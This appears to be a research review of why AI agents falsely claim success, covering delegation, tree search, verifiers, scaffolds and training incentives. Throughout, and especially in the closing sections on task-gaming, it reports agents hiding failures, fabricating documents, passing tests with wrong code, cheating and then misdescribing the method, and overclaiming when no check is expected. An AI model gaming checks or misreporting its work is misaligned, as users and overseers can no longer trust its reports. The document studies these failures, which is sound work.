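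Srinivasan and colleagues then estimated how much of the gap these behaviors could account for. Across the five models, the single agent's program caught 24.1 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team's. The difference shrank as the analysis adjusted for each behavior in turn:

| Adjusted for | Remaining difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Model only | 24.1 |
| Testing the whole program | 18.4 |
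| Discovering the harm as well | 16.8 |
| Trying to fix it as well | 3.9 |

Together, the three behaviors accounted for 84% of the difference. The experimenters assigned the agents to teams but did not assign the behaviors, so the behaviors may not have caused the difference. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the same behaviors accounted for only 16% of a smaller gap, and that result was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility may therefore be a much bigger problem in some jobs than in others.

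The study measured how safe the programs were, not whether the agents described them honestly. But an agent can't report a failure that it never discovers. In the migration, one coder could test the loader and another the email script, and both could truthfully report that their parts worked. The agents would find the 40 missing customers only if one of them compared the old database with the new one. A silent passthrough is closer to a misleading report, because an agent saw the problem and approved the work without mentioning it.

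Dividing the work does not always have this effect. When the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and let it edit every file, the programs caught 26.4 percentage points more of the cases than an ordinary team's programs did. About three quarters of that gain coincided with more testing, discovery and fixing. Adding reviewers did not reliably help.

### Do errors grow as they pass between agents?

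The best-known figure on error propagation comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using the same tools and a matched computing budget. The paper estimated an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents, whose outputs a program joined together without comparing them, and 4.4 when a central agent checked and combined the work.

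The 17-fold amplification figure for independent agents is an estimate, based on the text the agents generated, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Independent teams failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents, with average success rates of 37.0% and 46.6% respectively. The amplification figure also did not help to predict performance once Kim and colleagues had accounted for other measures of coordination, such as efficiency.

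They also found that a team's effect depends heavily on the task, which is more useful for reporting. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate questions, a centrally coordinated team raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. On planning tasks in a Minecraft-like crafting environment, where each step depends on the previous one, the same kind of team lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2%.

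OverclaimBench is more like the financial tasks than the crafting tasks, because its subagents can read files without waiting for one another. The lower overall misreporting rate with delegation may therefore not carry over to work that agents have to do in order. If agents on the crafting tasks misreported their failures at the rates from the delegation experiment, a single agent would fail 43.2% of the time and misreport 80.7% of those failures, for an overall misreporting rate of about 35%. The team would fail 71.8% of the time and misreport 93.8% of those failures, for an overall rate of about 67%. Kim and colleagues did not measure reporting, so the real rates could be very different. But when delegation makes a task harder to finish, more users would get a misleading report even if agents misreported the same share of their failures.

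## Do backtracking and tree search reduce failures, and do they reduce false reports?

Search often helps agents complete more tasks, although on some benchmarks running an ordinary agent several times helps just as much. No published study appears to have measured whether search makes agents' reports more truthful. A simple calculation suggests search could make false reports more common, because each extra attempt gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong result.

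Researchers use the word "search" for several different methods. Some agents make several complete attempts from the same starting point and keep the best one. Some backtrack, which means they return to a saved state partway through a task. Others try a different subgoal when one fails, without undoing anything.

### Several plans from the same starting point

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* has the broadest comparison, with three open models on four benchmarks. In one condition, "Flat ReAct", the model worked in a single-path loop without a plan. In another, "Plan+ReAct", the model wrote a plan first, then worked in the same loop with the plan supplied only as text, which it could ignore. In the third, the model chose one of four planning patterns, and a program ran the control loop for that pattern. The study also ran all four patterns on every task, regardless of the model's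 choice, and the results on search below come from those runs.

In the search pattern, the model writes up to four different plans, and a separate run carries out each plan in a freshly reset environment. A model writes a checklist of three to six criteria from the task description alone. A judge model then reads a summary of each run and marks each criterion as met or not met. The run with the highest score wins. The judge can't see the benchmark's grading. This pattern is a choice among complete attempts and involves no backtracking, because no run returns to an earlier point.

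Search made 3.35 attempts per task on average, which gives it an advantage over a single ReAct run. The study therefore also ran ReAct three times per task and had the same judge pick the best run. The "perfect pick" column shows how often at least one of those three runs succeeded.

| Success rate (%) | ReAct, once | ReAct, judge picks from three | ReAct, perfect pick from three | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
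| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 52.6 | 60.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 53.5 | 66.4 | 75.8 | 79.6 |
| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 59.4 | 58.0 |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6 | 33.2 | 38.6 | 54.8 | 57.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 41.0 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6 | 17.9 | 30.4 | 38.1 | 29.6 |

On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, search did better than ReAct did even when credited with the best of its three runs on each task, so extra attempts can't explain the advantage. The instructions for the search pattern call for plans that differ in substance, such as in where to look for an object, whereas repeated ReAct runs may keep looking in the same places. The prompts also differed, so the variety of plans may not fully explain the advantage.

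On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, search did no better than three ReAct runs with a judge. ReAct led by about one point, which is within the variation between repeated runs. Qwen3.6 scored 29.6% with search and 17.9% with a single ReAct run, but extra attempts account for all of that gain. On the fourth benchmark, Mind2Web, both models succeeded too rarely for the differences to mean much. The third model, Gemma-4, did slightly worse with search than with one ReAct run on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks (30.6% against 31.8%).

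### Returning to a saved state

Li and colleagues compared TreeFlex, which does backtrack, with ReAct and the delegating agent FoldAgent on 150 hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents. All three used the same small model, trained separately for each design, and the same limit on context length. TreeFlex answered 48.8% of the questions correctly on average, FoldAgent 42.8% and ReAct 41.5%.

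TreeFlex also made about 30 searches and page reads per run, compared with about 5 for ReAct. To compare them for a similar amount of work, Li and colleagues took a majority vote over five ReAct runs, which together made 27 searches and reads. The vote was right 44.0% of the time, which narrowed TreeFlex's lead from 7.3 to 4.8 points. Repeating ReAct helped so little because the runs mostly opened the same documents. Eight ReAct runs together opened about five different documents per question and read 34% of the documents with relevant evidence, no more than a single TreeFlex run.

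Most of the gain came from hard questions. On questions that a separate ReAct agent had failed in all eight attempts, TreeFlex answered 13.4% correctly and ReAct 3.9%. On easy questions they were nearly equal (92.7% and 90.5%).

On SWE-bench Verified, a trained TreeFlex resolved 54.9% of the tasks and a trained FoldAgent resolved 43.3%. FoldAgent resolved 45.2% when instructed to delegate one small step at a time. This comparison did not include ReAct. Before training, TreeFlex led the step-by-step version of FoldAgent by only 1.6 points, which could be chance.

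It isn't clear that backtracking caused these gains. On the software tasks, training made TreeFlex return to earlier states much less often, yet it solved more tasks. On the research questions, Li and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in how training weighted the parts of a run. Late in training, they branched in 59%, 66% and 83% of their runs, yet their test scores were within 2.1 points of each other. TreeFlex may benefit as much from working in shorter contexts, or from reviewing each proposal before accepting it, as from backtracking.

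*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) tested the choice of branch more directly. It replaced the selection rule in MLEvolve, an agent that enters machine-learning competitions, with Thompson sampling, which favors branches that have done well but sometimes tries others. With all other settings unchanged, the new rule beat the old one in five of nine competitions, tied in one and lost in three, a difference that could easily be luck.

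### Trying something else after a failed subgoal

ReAcTree can try an alternative when a subgoal fails, but it never restores an earlier state. Choi and colleagues tested it on 100 household tasks in which the agent could see only part of the house. With the model Qwen 2.5 72B, ReAcTree completed 61% of the tasks, compared with 31% for ReAct. Both agents could look up where they had previously seen an object.

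Choi and colleagues then removed some of ReAcTree's control rules. With only the sequence rule, which makes the whole sequence fail if one subgoal fails, ReAcTree completed 46% of the tasks. Adding the fallback rule, which tries the next option after a failure, raised this to 61%. With LLaMA 3.1 70B, the same change raised the completion rate from 36% to 58%. The versions also used different example runs, so the rule may not account for the full difference.

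Alternative plans are not enough if the agent generates them too early. Tree-Planner, another method in the comparison, samples up to 50 plans before the agent has seen the house and merges them into a tree. If none of the plans fits the house, Tree-Planner cannot recover. With Qwen 2.5 72B, it completed 9% of the tasks, while ReAct completed 26% even without the lookup.

Like ADaPT, ReAcTree can try another approach only if its agents report failure, so honest reports between agents also make the system more reliable. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have a "limited capability to recognize failures". They sorted 39 failed runs by cause, such as searching incompletely or confusing one object with another, but not by whether the agent had reported success.

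### Why resets and scoring matter

Search is easiest to use where the scaffold can restore the environment quickly. *DeltaBox* (2026), a paper on saving and restoring sandboxes (isolated environments where an agent runs commands), points out that *N* independent attempts need *N* copies of the starting environment. A tree search also has to restore states from the middle of a run, which is fast in a text simulation but may be slow for a large database. Even when resets are fast, the extra work of searching takes time. On SWE-bench Verified, a TreeFlex run took 29 minutes on average, compared with 10 for the step-by-step version of FoldAgent.

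Search also requires a way to recognize the best branch. When DeepSeek-V4 ran ReAct three times on each WebArena task, at least one run succeeded on 59.4% of the tasks, but the run that the judge picked succeeded on only 45.2%. A single run succeeded on 45.5%, so the judge's choice was no better than a random one.

External checks, such as running the code, are usually more reliable than a model's own assessment, according to *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026), but they require tools built for each kind of task. The agents in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* could not run tests on SWE-bench Verified, which may be one reason search helped so little there. Tests can also miss errors. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a program that passed a benchmark's whole test suite but gave a wrong result on a new input designed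 to expose errors.

### How a fallible verifier affects the report

Suppose an agent tries up to *N* independent branches. It reports success with the first branch that the verifier accepts, and reports failure if the verifier accepts none. Each branch truly succeeds with probability *p*. The verifier accepts a true success with probability *t* and a failed branch with probability *f*. The probability that it accepts any given branch is

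a = pt + (1 − p)f

The agent reports failure only if the verifier rejects all *N* branches, which has probability (1 − a)^N. Otherwise it reports success. Of the accepted branches, a share pt/a are true successes and a share (1 − p)f/a are failures, so

P(true success) = (pt/a) × (1 − (1 − a)^N)

P(false success) = ((1 − p)f/a) × (1 − (1 − a)^N)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the formula for true success when a system picks at random among the accepted attempts, which gives the same probability as taking the first. True success can't rise above pt/a, however many branches the agent tries.

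The table uses invented values: p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3.

| Branches | True success | False success | Reported failure | Conditional misreporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 24% | 58% | 29% |
| 2 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 53% |
| 5 | 40% | 53% | 7% | 89% |
| 10 | 43% | 57% | under 1% | 99% |

With five branches instead of one, the agent delivers a correct result more than twice as often. It also falsely claims success more than twice as often and almost never admits failure. The overall misreporting rate (the false success column) and the conditional rate both rise, but with delegation on OverclaimBench, the overall rate fell while the conditional rate rose.

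About 57% of the success reports are false at every value of *N*, because each branch has to pass the same check. But as *N* increases, more users receive a success report and fewer receive a warning.

If the verifier never accepts a failed branch (f = 0), there are no false successes. Going from one branch to five then raises true success from 18% to 63% and lowers reported failure from 82% to 37%. True success in the table is only 40% because a false acceptance sometimes stops the search before it reaches a branch that works. With f = 0.05, five branches give 58% true success, 13% false success and 29% reported failure. In this example, improving the verifier helps more than adding branches, since even unlimited branches with f = 0.3 could not raise true success above 43%.

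Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured something close to this for short programs. They had models write 200 programs per task, accepted the first one that passed a basic set of tests, and used a much larger set to check whether it was correct. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one lost a fixed number of points, and finding no acceptable program earned nothing. The best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even though there was no penalty for making more. When a wrong program lost more points than a correct one earned, the best number was sometimes zero.

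The formula can't produce an intermediate best number of attempts, because if every task has the same *p*, extra attempts either always help or always hurt, depending on the penalty. Stroebl and colleagues explain that tasks differ in difficulty. Attempts at easy tasks produce a correct program early, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

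A stronger model helps less than one might expect. Stroebl and colleagues found that when a stronger model wrote the programs, a smaller share of those that passed the basic tests were wrong. But Iyengar found that a stronger model's wrong programs were more likely to pass. In the formula, a stronger model raises *p* and may also raise *f*.

### When branches fail together

Real branches are rarely independent. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B solves 27% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark on an average attempt. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Verifiers also tend to make mistakes on the same answers. In one set, about a third of the wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of eight judge models.

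The two kinds of clustering have opposite effects on false reports. Each case below uses the same averages as the earlier example, so a single branch would give 18% true success, 24% false success and 58% reported failure.

| Five branches | True success | False success | Reported failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task alike, all branches independent | 40% | 53% | 7% |
| Half the tasks impossible, p = 0.4 on the rest | 33% | 58% | 9% |
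| Verifier accepts every wrong result on 30% of tasks and none on the rest | 50% | 24% | 26% |
| All five branches identical, with identical verdicts | 18% | 24% | 58% |

On an impossible task, search repeatedly sends wrong results to the verifier, which accepts at least one 83% of the time. If the verifier errs only on certain tasks, though, extra branches add almost no false successes. On those tasks it would already have accepted the first branch's wrong result, and on the others it accepts only real successes.

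In the migration, a verifier that checks only whether the loader exited normally would accept the 960 records every time, and one that counts the records would always reject them. Repeated attempts wouldn't make either more likely to accept an incomplete load. The risk grows with search when the judge is inconsistent, because each new branch is another chance for it to make a mistake. It might reject "960 loaded, 40 rejected" in four branches and accept it in the fifth.

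The formula also leaves out feedback. When TreeFlex rejects a proposal, its next instruction can make the next proposal more likely to be accepted without making its result correct, as with the earlier script that skipped the 40 bad records.

### Is search worse than a single path?

Whether search reduces false reports depends on how often the single-path agent misreports its failures. With p = 0.2 and no verifier, a single-path agent fails 80% of the time. If it misreports two thirds of those failures, it makes a false claim in 53% of all runs, the same as the search with five independent branches. At the 80.7% rate that Smyth and colleagues measured for agents working alone on OverclaimBench, it would make a false claim in about 65% of runs, so search would reduce false reports. The 65% figure combines an invented failure rate with a misreporting rate from a different task, so it's only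 an illustration.

A single branch with the verifier would lower the rate of false claims further, to 24% of runs. In this model, the verifier reduces false reports, and each added branch reverses part of that reduction but increases the number of completed tasks.

Search can also leave the verifier unable to reject every attempt. The search pattern in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* returns the highest-scoring run, however low its score. Such a system always has a result to present, so it reports failure only if it states in the final text that the best attempt fell short.

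### The missing measurement

The experiments on search grade an answer, a program or the final state of an environment. None compares what the agent told its user with what it had done, so there is no measured misreporting rate for tree search, overall or conditional.

The nearest substitute comes from Li and colleagues, who recorded whether the agent submitted its work as finished in each SWE-bench Verified run. Subtracting the correct submissions from all submissions leaves the runs in which a trained agent submitted a wrong solution.

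| Trained system | Runs submitted | Submitted but wrong | Share of unresolved runs that were submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoldAgent | 17.4% | 4.0% | 7% |
| FoldAgent, step by step | 69.5% | 28.7% | 52% |
| TreeFlex | 90.1% | 36.5% | 81% |

TreeFlex resolved the most tasks and also submitted the most wrong solutions, as the formula predicts. Those wrong submissions were not necessarily false reports, because an agent could submit a partial solution and describe its gaps in the accompanying message, and Li and colleagues did not grade those messages. The FoldAgent runs without a submission often stopped at a limit, so they were more often missing reports than honest ones. Training may also have contributed. TreeFlex received no reward for approving either a wrong solution or no solution, so it had no reason to hold back when it was unsure.

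The search pattern in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* has the information for an honest report but discards it at the last step. A judge marks which criteria the winning run met before the model writes its final answer. The model must then write one factual sentence about what the agent accomplished, without scores. If the winning run met three of five criteria, the user may never learn that it missed the other two. The study has the final sentences and the benchmark's verdicts, so researchers could compare them without running the agents again.

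Search could also improve a report in ways that success rates don't measure. In one TreeFlex training run, the agent had to identify a song from several clues, including the date of its music video. It suggested the right song almost immediately but gave a date for the video without any evidence. It then found press releases with a different date, looked for a rival song on a new branch, found none, and rechecked the sources. It finally submitted the same song, with a date that the sources supported. A grader that looks only at the answer would score both versions as correct.

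## How much depends on the model and its training rather than on the design?

Agents with the same design can report their failures very differently if they run on different models. On one customer-service benchmark, one model falsely claimed success in 13% of its failed runs and another in 79%. No design change described so far moved the conditional misreporting rate as much. Design may still matter a lot, because most studies that try to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's measure how often agents complete tasks, not how honestly they report, and some compare scaffolds that barely differ.

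### A study that credits the model

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks from eight scientific domains, using an evaluation framework called Corral. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required forming and testing hypotheses, such as working out which metal ions a solution contained. The agents combined three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) with two scaffolds.

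Ríos-García and colleagues estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning abilities from its answers to questions in each domain. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted success from those abilities, the task, the scaffold and the level of detail in the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in success, the task environment and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot fix how these agents reason.

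The 1.5% figure can't support such a broad conclusion, because both scaffolds followed a single path. One was ReAct, in which the model writes its reasoning and its tool calls in one stream of text. The other used model providers' structured format for tool calls. The loops were otherwise the same. Neither scaffold had a separate planner, subagents or a way to return to an earlier state, so the study doesn't show how much those features matter.

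The share of variance attributed to the scaffold also depends on how much the models differ. Suppose one scaffold always solves 6 percentage points more tasks than another. If three models average 30%, 50% and 70%, the scaffold accounts for about 3% of the variance in the six results. If they average 48%, 50% and 52%, it accounts for 77%. The models in Corral were far apart, since its version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

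Agents in the study also ignored evidence in 68% of runs, meaning that they gathered a result and went on without using it. In the migration, an agent that read "960 loaded, 40 rejected" and went straight on to the emails would count as ignoring evidence. Agents revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the steps of each run, and its labels agreed with human ones 95.7% of the time in a sample of 25 runs.

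Such an agent could still mention the 40 records in its report, so 68% is not a misreporting rate. It isn't a failure rate either, since agents ignored evidence most often in the procedural tasks (82%), where they were most successful, and least often in the hypothesis-driven ones (60%). Ríos-García and colleagues labeled only ReAct runs, because those contained written reasoning, so we can't tell from the labels whether agents ignore evidence equally often in other scaffolds.

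In one of their experiments, they started some runs with steps copied from an earlier successful run. In the procedural domains, one or two such steps were enough to raise the success rate. In the harder domains, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. A better context evidently can't always make up for a weak model, but the experiment changed what the agent had read, not how it divided the work.

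### Scaffolds that differ more

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger effects on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and file reading. Starace tested five models with three scaffolds: ReAct, a planner-executor agent, and a three-role agent in which a planner divides the task, an actor carries out the parts and a rater reviews the progress. In runs unaffected by a fault in Anthropic's interface, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with the three-role agent. When Starace counted the affected runs as wrong, the gap between Opus's best and worst scaffolds was 14 points.

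Even the 28-point gap may not be due to the division of work, because the ReAct agent had an interactive browser instead of the search tool and text editor that the other two agents had. The planner-executor and three-role agents had identical tools, so the comparison between them is cleaner. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86% correctly as a planner-executor agent and 75% in the three-role design. But on the easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst as a planner-executor agent, answering 23% correctly, about half its score with its best scaffold.

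*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) found similar interactions between models and scaffolds in 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks. On a set of website tasks, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. If the best scaffold depends on the model, a single success rate can't describe a scaffold across models. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark also usually beat a general-purpose one, winning 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific papers and 11 of 12 on fixing software bugs.

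Switching scaffolds hardly changes the success rate but does change how agents fail. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source coding scaffolds on 50 tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. Token use per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. Most failures with Goose were reasoning errors. Failures with OpenHands-SDK typically involved verification or the turn limit, while agents in OpenCode tended to idle or run out of time. The same patterns appeared with both models, so Vats and Golev attribute them to the scaffolds.

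Those patterns could matter a great deal for reporting, because an agent that reasons badly may finish with a confident false claim, while one that runs out of turns may leave no report at all. Two scaffolds could therefore fail on the same number of tasks but mislead their users at very different rates. Vats and Golev did not measure how often users were misled, but their results show why a small effect on task success doesn't necessarily mean a small effect on honesty.

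Kapoor and colleagues found a scaffold that interfered with how agents declined to answer. A benchmark of web questions required agents to return a blank answer if they could not find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Agents sometimes explained in the answer field why they were declining, and the benchmark treated the explanation as an attempted answer. The model had admitted the failure, but the benchmark counted the admission as an error because the instructions conflicted.

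### Large differences between models

The 13% and 79% come from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Advani took 9,876 runs by eight models from its public leaderboard and sorted the 1,730 failed runs by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot". This method classed 36% of them as false successes and 44% as honest failures. The rest contained both kinds of phrase or neither. The method's labels matched human labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

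GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of false success, at 13% of its failed runs. The two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, had rates of roughly 30% to 35%, and the two Gemini 3 models and GLM-5 had rates of roughly 40% to 50%. The two Qwen models had the highest rates, with Qwen3-Max-Thinking at 79%. That model reasons at length before acting, but according to Advani, its reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

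These rates pool the three kinds of company, which could distort the ranking. Only 3% of failures in the telecom tasks were false successes, compared with 45% for the airline and about 47% for the retailer, so a model that failed mostly on telecom tasks would look more honest. This could explain GPT-5.2's 13% only if about three quarters of its failures were in telecom, compared with about a quarter for all eight models together. No mix of tasks could explain Qwen3-Max-Thinking's 79%, because it is above the average for each kind of company. So at least the upper end of the range reflects a difference between the models or in how the leaderboard entries were set up.

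*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* removes that last uncertainty by running 11 models in the same scaffold. Each of its 200 tasks contains an obstacle that keeps the agent from doing what the user asked. In some, the file-reading tool is broken. In others, the agent can open the file but it doesn't contain the answer, or the agent can't open the file but finds a readable one with a similar name. In the rest, the agent has to download and analyze a document, but it has no download tool or the document doesn't exist.

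GPT-5 judged whether each final answer disclosed the problem. An agent that guessed or invented a document still counted as honest if it told the user, or even if the invented document contained a hint that it was not real. Because no run could succeed as instructed, the rates below are all conditional misreporting rates.

| Obstacle | Lowest rate of hiding it | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
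| Broken reading tool | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 62.5% | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| File lacks the answer | 55% (Llama 3.1) | 76.4% | 90% (Kimi K2) |
| Similar file nearby | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 53.6% | 90% (GLM-4.5) |
| No download tool | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 72.1% | 97.5% (Llama 3.1 and a DeepSeek model) |
| Document doesn't exist | 0% (GPT-5) | 60.7% | 82.5% (the same DeepSeek model) |

The rate in the row about a similar file covers agents that used that file's contents without mentioning the switch or the failure to open the right file. When the document didn't exist, agents fabricated it without saying so in 45% of runs on average.

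The models differ widely in honesty, but their ranking changes with the type of task. Llama 3.1 almost never passed off the wrong file as the right one, yet it hid nearly every failed download when the tool was missing. GPT-5 always disclosed that a document did not exist, but hid the missing download tool in 72.5% of runs. A single honesty score for each model would not show these reversals. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since each type has only a few dozen tasks.

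### The same model with a different prompt or tool

Prompts and tools can change misreporting about as much as a change of model does. Three of the 11 models repeated some of the tasks with different instructions:

| Change | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told not to guess and to report problems | 64% → 25% | 83% → 50% | 78% → 30% |
| No required answer format | 88% → 48% | 95% → 73% | 88% → 53% |
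| Asked only to download, with no analysis afterward | 90% → 70% | 90% → 76% | 63% → 60% |

The figures are the share of runs in which the agent hid the problem, before and after each change. The tasks differ between rows. An instruction to be honest helped a lot but left between a quarter and half of the failures hidden. The effect of the answer format is more surprising, but an agent that has to choose one of four options, or return only a number, may have nowhere to write that it could not open the file. Many scaffolds require a fixed format because another program has to read the answers, so they may cause some of the false reports that people attribute to the model.

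The 2026 conference slides for *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* add a test of a tool for reporting failure. With the tool available, the share of runs that hid a broken file reader fell from 92.5% to 25%. That drop is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 11 models on the same kind of task. The tool helped less in other situations. When agents had no download tool, for example, the rate fell only from 97.5% to 87.5%.

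This also matters for the AppWorld results, where two designs never reported failure and may have had no way to do so. A user could easily mistake a missing option for a dishonest model. But a missing option can't explain the remaining 25%, because the agents had a tool for reporting failure.

Of these studies, only the delegation experiment by Smyth and colleagues varied both the model and the division of work while measuring misreporting. When the models worked alone, the gap in conditional misreporting between Claude and GPT models was only somewhat larger than the increase among Claude models when they had to delegate. Which factor appears to matter more depends on which models and designs researchers compare.

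### What developers notice in ordinary work

Developers also run into false reports outside benchmarks. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, or about 3,600, the agent had misreported its own work. A typical example is an agent that announces a successful upload or deployment just before the developer finds that it failed. Only violations of explicit instructions and misunderstandings of what the developer wanted were more common than misreporting.

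The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of reports, so it can't be compared with the benchmark rates. It also omits false reports that the developer didn't notice or fixed without comment.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints became less frequent overall, but false reports made up a growing share of them. This is only weak evidence that newer models write better code without becoming more candid. Later months contain more sessions from command-line agents, where misreporting made up 26.7% of the episodes, compared with 20.4% for agents inside code editors. When Tang and colleagues examined the two groups separately, the rise in the share of false reports was no longer statistically significant in either.

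The difference between command-line and editor agents doesn't show the effect of design alone either, because the two groups used different products for different work. Tang and colleagues also could not compare models, because one of their two collections of sessions did not record the model, and almost 95% of the responses in the other came from Claude models. In about half of the episodes of misreporting, the cause was not clear from the conversation.

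### Why training might reward a false claim

Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and replies that sound complete, because both are easier to measure than honesty. This is a common explanation for false reports. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader gives a high score to a false claim of success, training makes such claims more likely.

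When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave this kind of explanation for false claims by its o3 model. It said that a reasoning model may learn to lie about finishing a task because lying can earn a high reward.

A simple calculation shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose an agent has failed a task during training. If it claims success, the grader believes the claim with probability q and awards 1 point. If the grader doesn't believe it, the agent loses c points. An honest admission earns r points. A false claim then earns more on average when

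q − (1 − q)c > r

which is the same as

q > (r + c) / (1 + c)

If admissions earn no points (r = 0) and rejected claims lose none (c = 0), false claims score higher on average than admissions even if the grader accepts only one in a hundred. If a rejected claim loses a full point (c = 1), false claims score higher only when the grader accepts more than half of them. Also awarding 0.2 points for an admission (r = 0.2) raises that threshold to 60%.

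The calculation assumes that the report affects the grade. Many coding tasks are graded by automatic tests instead, and the report doesn't change the score. Training on these tests doesn't directly reward false claims of success, but it could still make them a habit. Nearly every passing run ends with a report of success, and training reinforces the whole run, including the report, so a model might learn to end every run that way. It would not learn from these tests how to describe a failure, because failed runs earn no reward however they are described.

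*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* suggests that because developers train models to give answers that look helpful and complete, a model may do so even when it has no answer. It also suggests that a model may treat a tool's error message as a minor problem and continue, because the message is just another line of text in the context, with no rule about what to do next.

The evidence is mostly indirect, since outsiders rarely know how a company trained its model. GPT-5's results are probably the most informative. OpenAI took steps in training to reduce deception, and the study suggests that this is why GPT-5 did so well when a document didn't exist. If so, training can nearly eliminate one kind of false report. But GPT-5 still hid a broken file reader in 62.5% of runs, so the training did not carry over reliably to other kinds of failure.

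### Does a model overclaim less when it expects a check?

In experiments from August 2026, researchers investigated why models "task-game", meaning they do something that only looks like completing the task. For example, a model may falsely claim success or alter code so that it passes a particular test. Most of the experiments used DeepSeek v4 Pro.

In one of them, the agent had to make a dashboard load in under 150 milliseconds without changing what it displayed. It was to mark the work as ready if it succeeded, and otherwise undo its changes and leave the work as a draft. The agent could measure the speed and check the display on its own, but the project's automatic check was switched off. In one run, the agent got under the limit by changing the display, noted in its reasoning that the automatic check would not catch this, and marked the work as ready.

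The researchers reran the model many times from just before that decision. When they added a notice that the check was active again, the model stopped marking unfinished work as ready. A notice that the check was still off made little difference, so a reminder of the check alone does not explain the drop. This shows that a model's expectation of being checked can determine whether it makes a false claim, but the model had behaved this way in only 2 of 77 runs, too few to show that this is the usual cause.

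In another run, a busy computer made the speed measurements unreliable. The agent never measured a time under 150 milliseconds, but it estimated that the dashboard would be fast enough on a quieter machine and marked it as ready. The notice about the check did not help. The model marked the work as ready in 73 of 96 continuations without the notice and in 55 of 57 with it, often reasoning that it could try again if the check failed. Telling an agent about a check may therefore not make its reports honest if it has already persuaded itself that the work is good enough.

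The scoring rule also mattered. In a programming task with one faulty test, the model could pass all six tests only by writing code for the wrong answer. It was more than ten times as likely to do this when anything short of a full pass earned nothing as when it could earn partial credit. In one version of the task, it did this 12.2% of the time without a tool for asking the user a question and 0.4% of the time with one. Like the tool for reporting failure, this tool gave the model an honest alternative and made dishonesty much less common.

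Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, had to guess a secret number but could cheat by reading the file that contained it. It cheated less when told that a grader would review its commands. It did not cheat less when told instead that a summary of its work would form part of the grade. In that case it cheated in 50 of 89 runs, and 46 of those 50 summaries falsely described a legitimate method and did not mention the file.

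The models' written reasoning didn't always show a plan to mislead. When the researchers replayed the end of the run with unreliable measurements, DeepSeek v4 Pro invented benchmark results in 38 of 100 descriptions of its work. Its reasoning before these claims was often just a remark that it was time to summarize. The researchers suggest that misleading summaries may be a habit reinforced by training, but they did not test this by changing the training.

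These experiments also make it harder to separate the model from the design. The scaffold supplies the prompt, the tools and any automatic checks, so it influences whether the model expects its work to be checked. Training determines how the model responds to that expectation. The same model could be candid in a scaffold that announces a check and misleading in one that doesn't, even if both scaffolds follow a single path.

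### Could training in one scaffold teach the habit?

A model needs a scaffold to act during training, and training can change how it uses that scaffold. TreeFlex, for example, returned to earlier states much less often in coding tasks after training. Reporting habits could develop in the same way. Greenblatt, who had no access to the training, suggests that Claude Opus 4.5 learned to wrap up early because its training scaffolds handled compaction badly.

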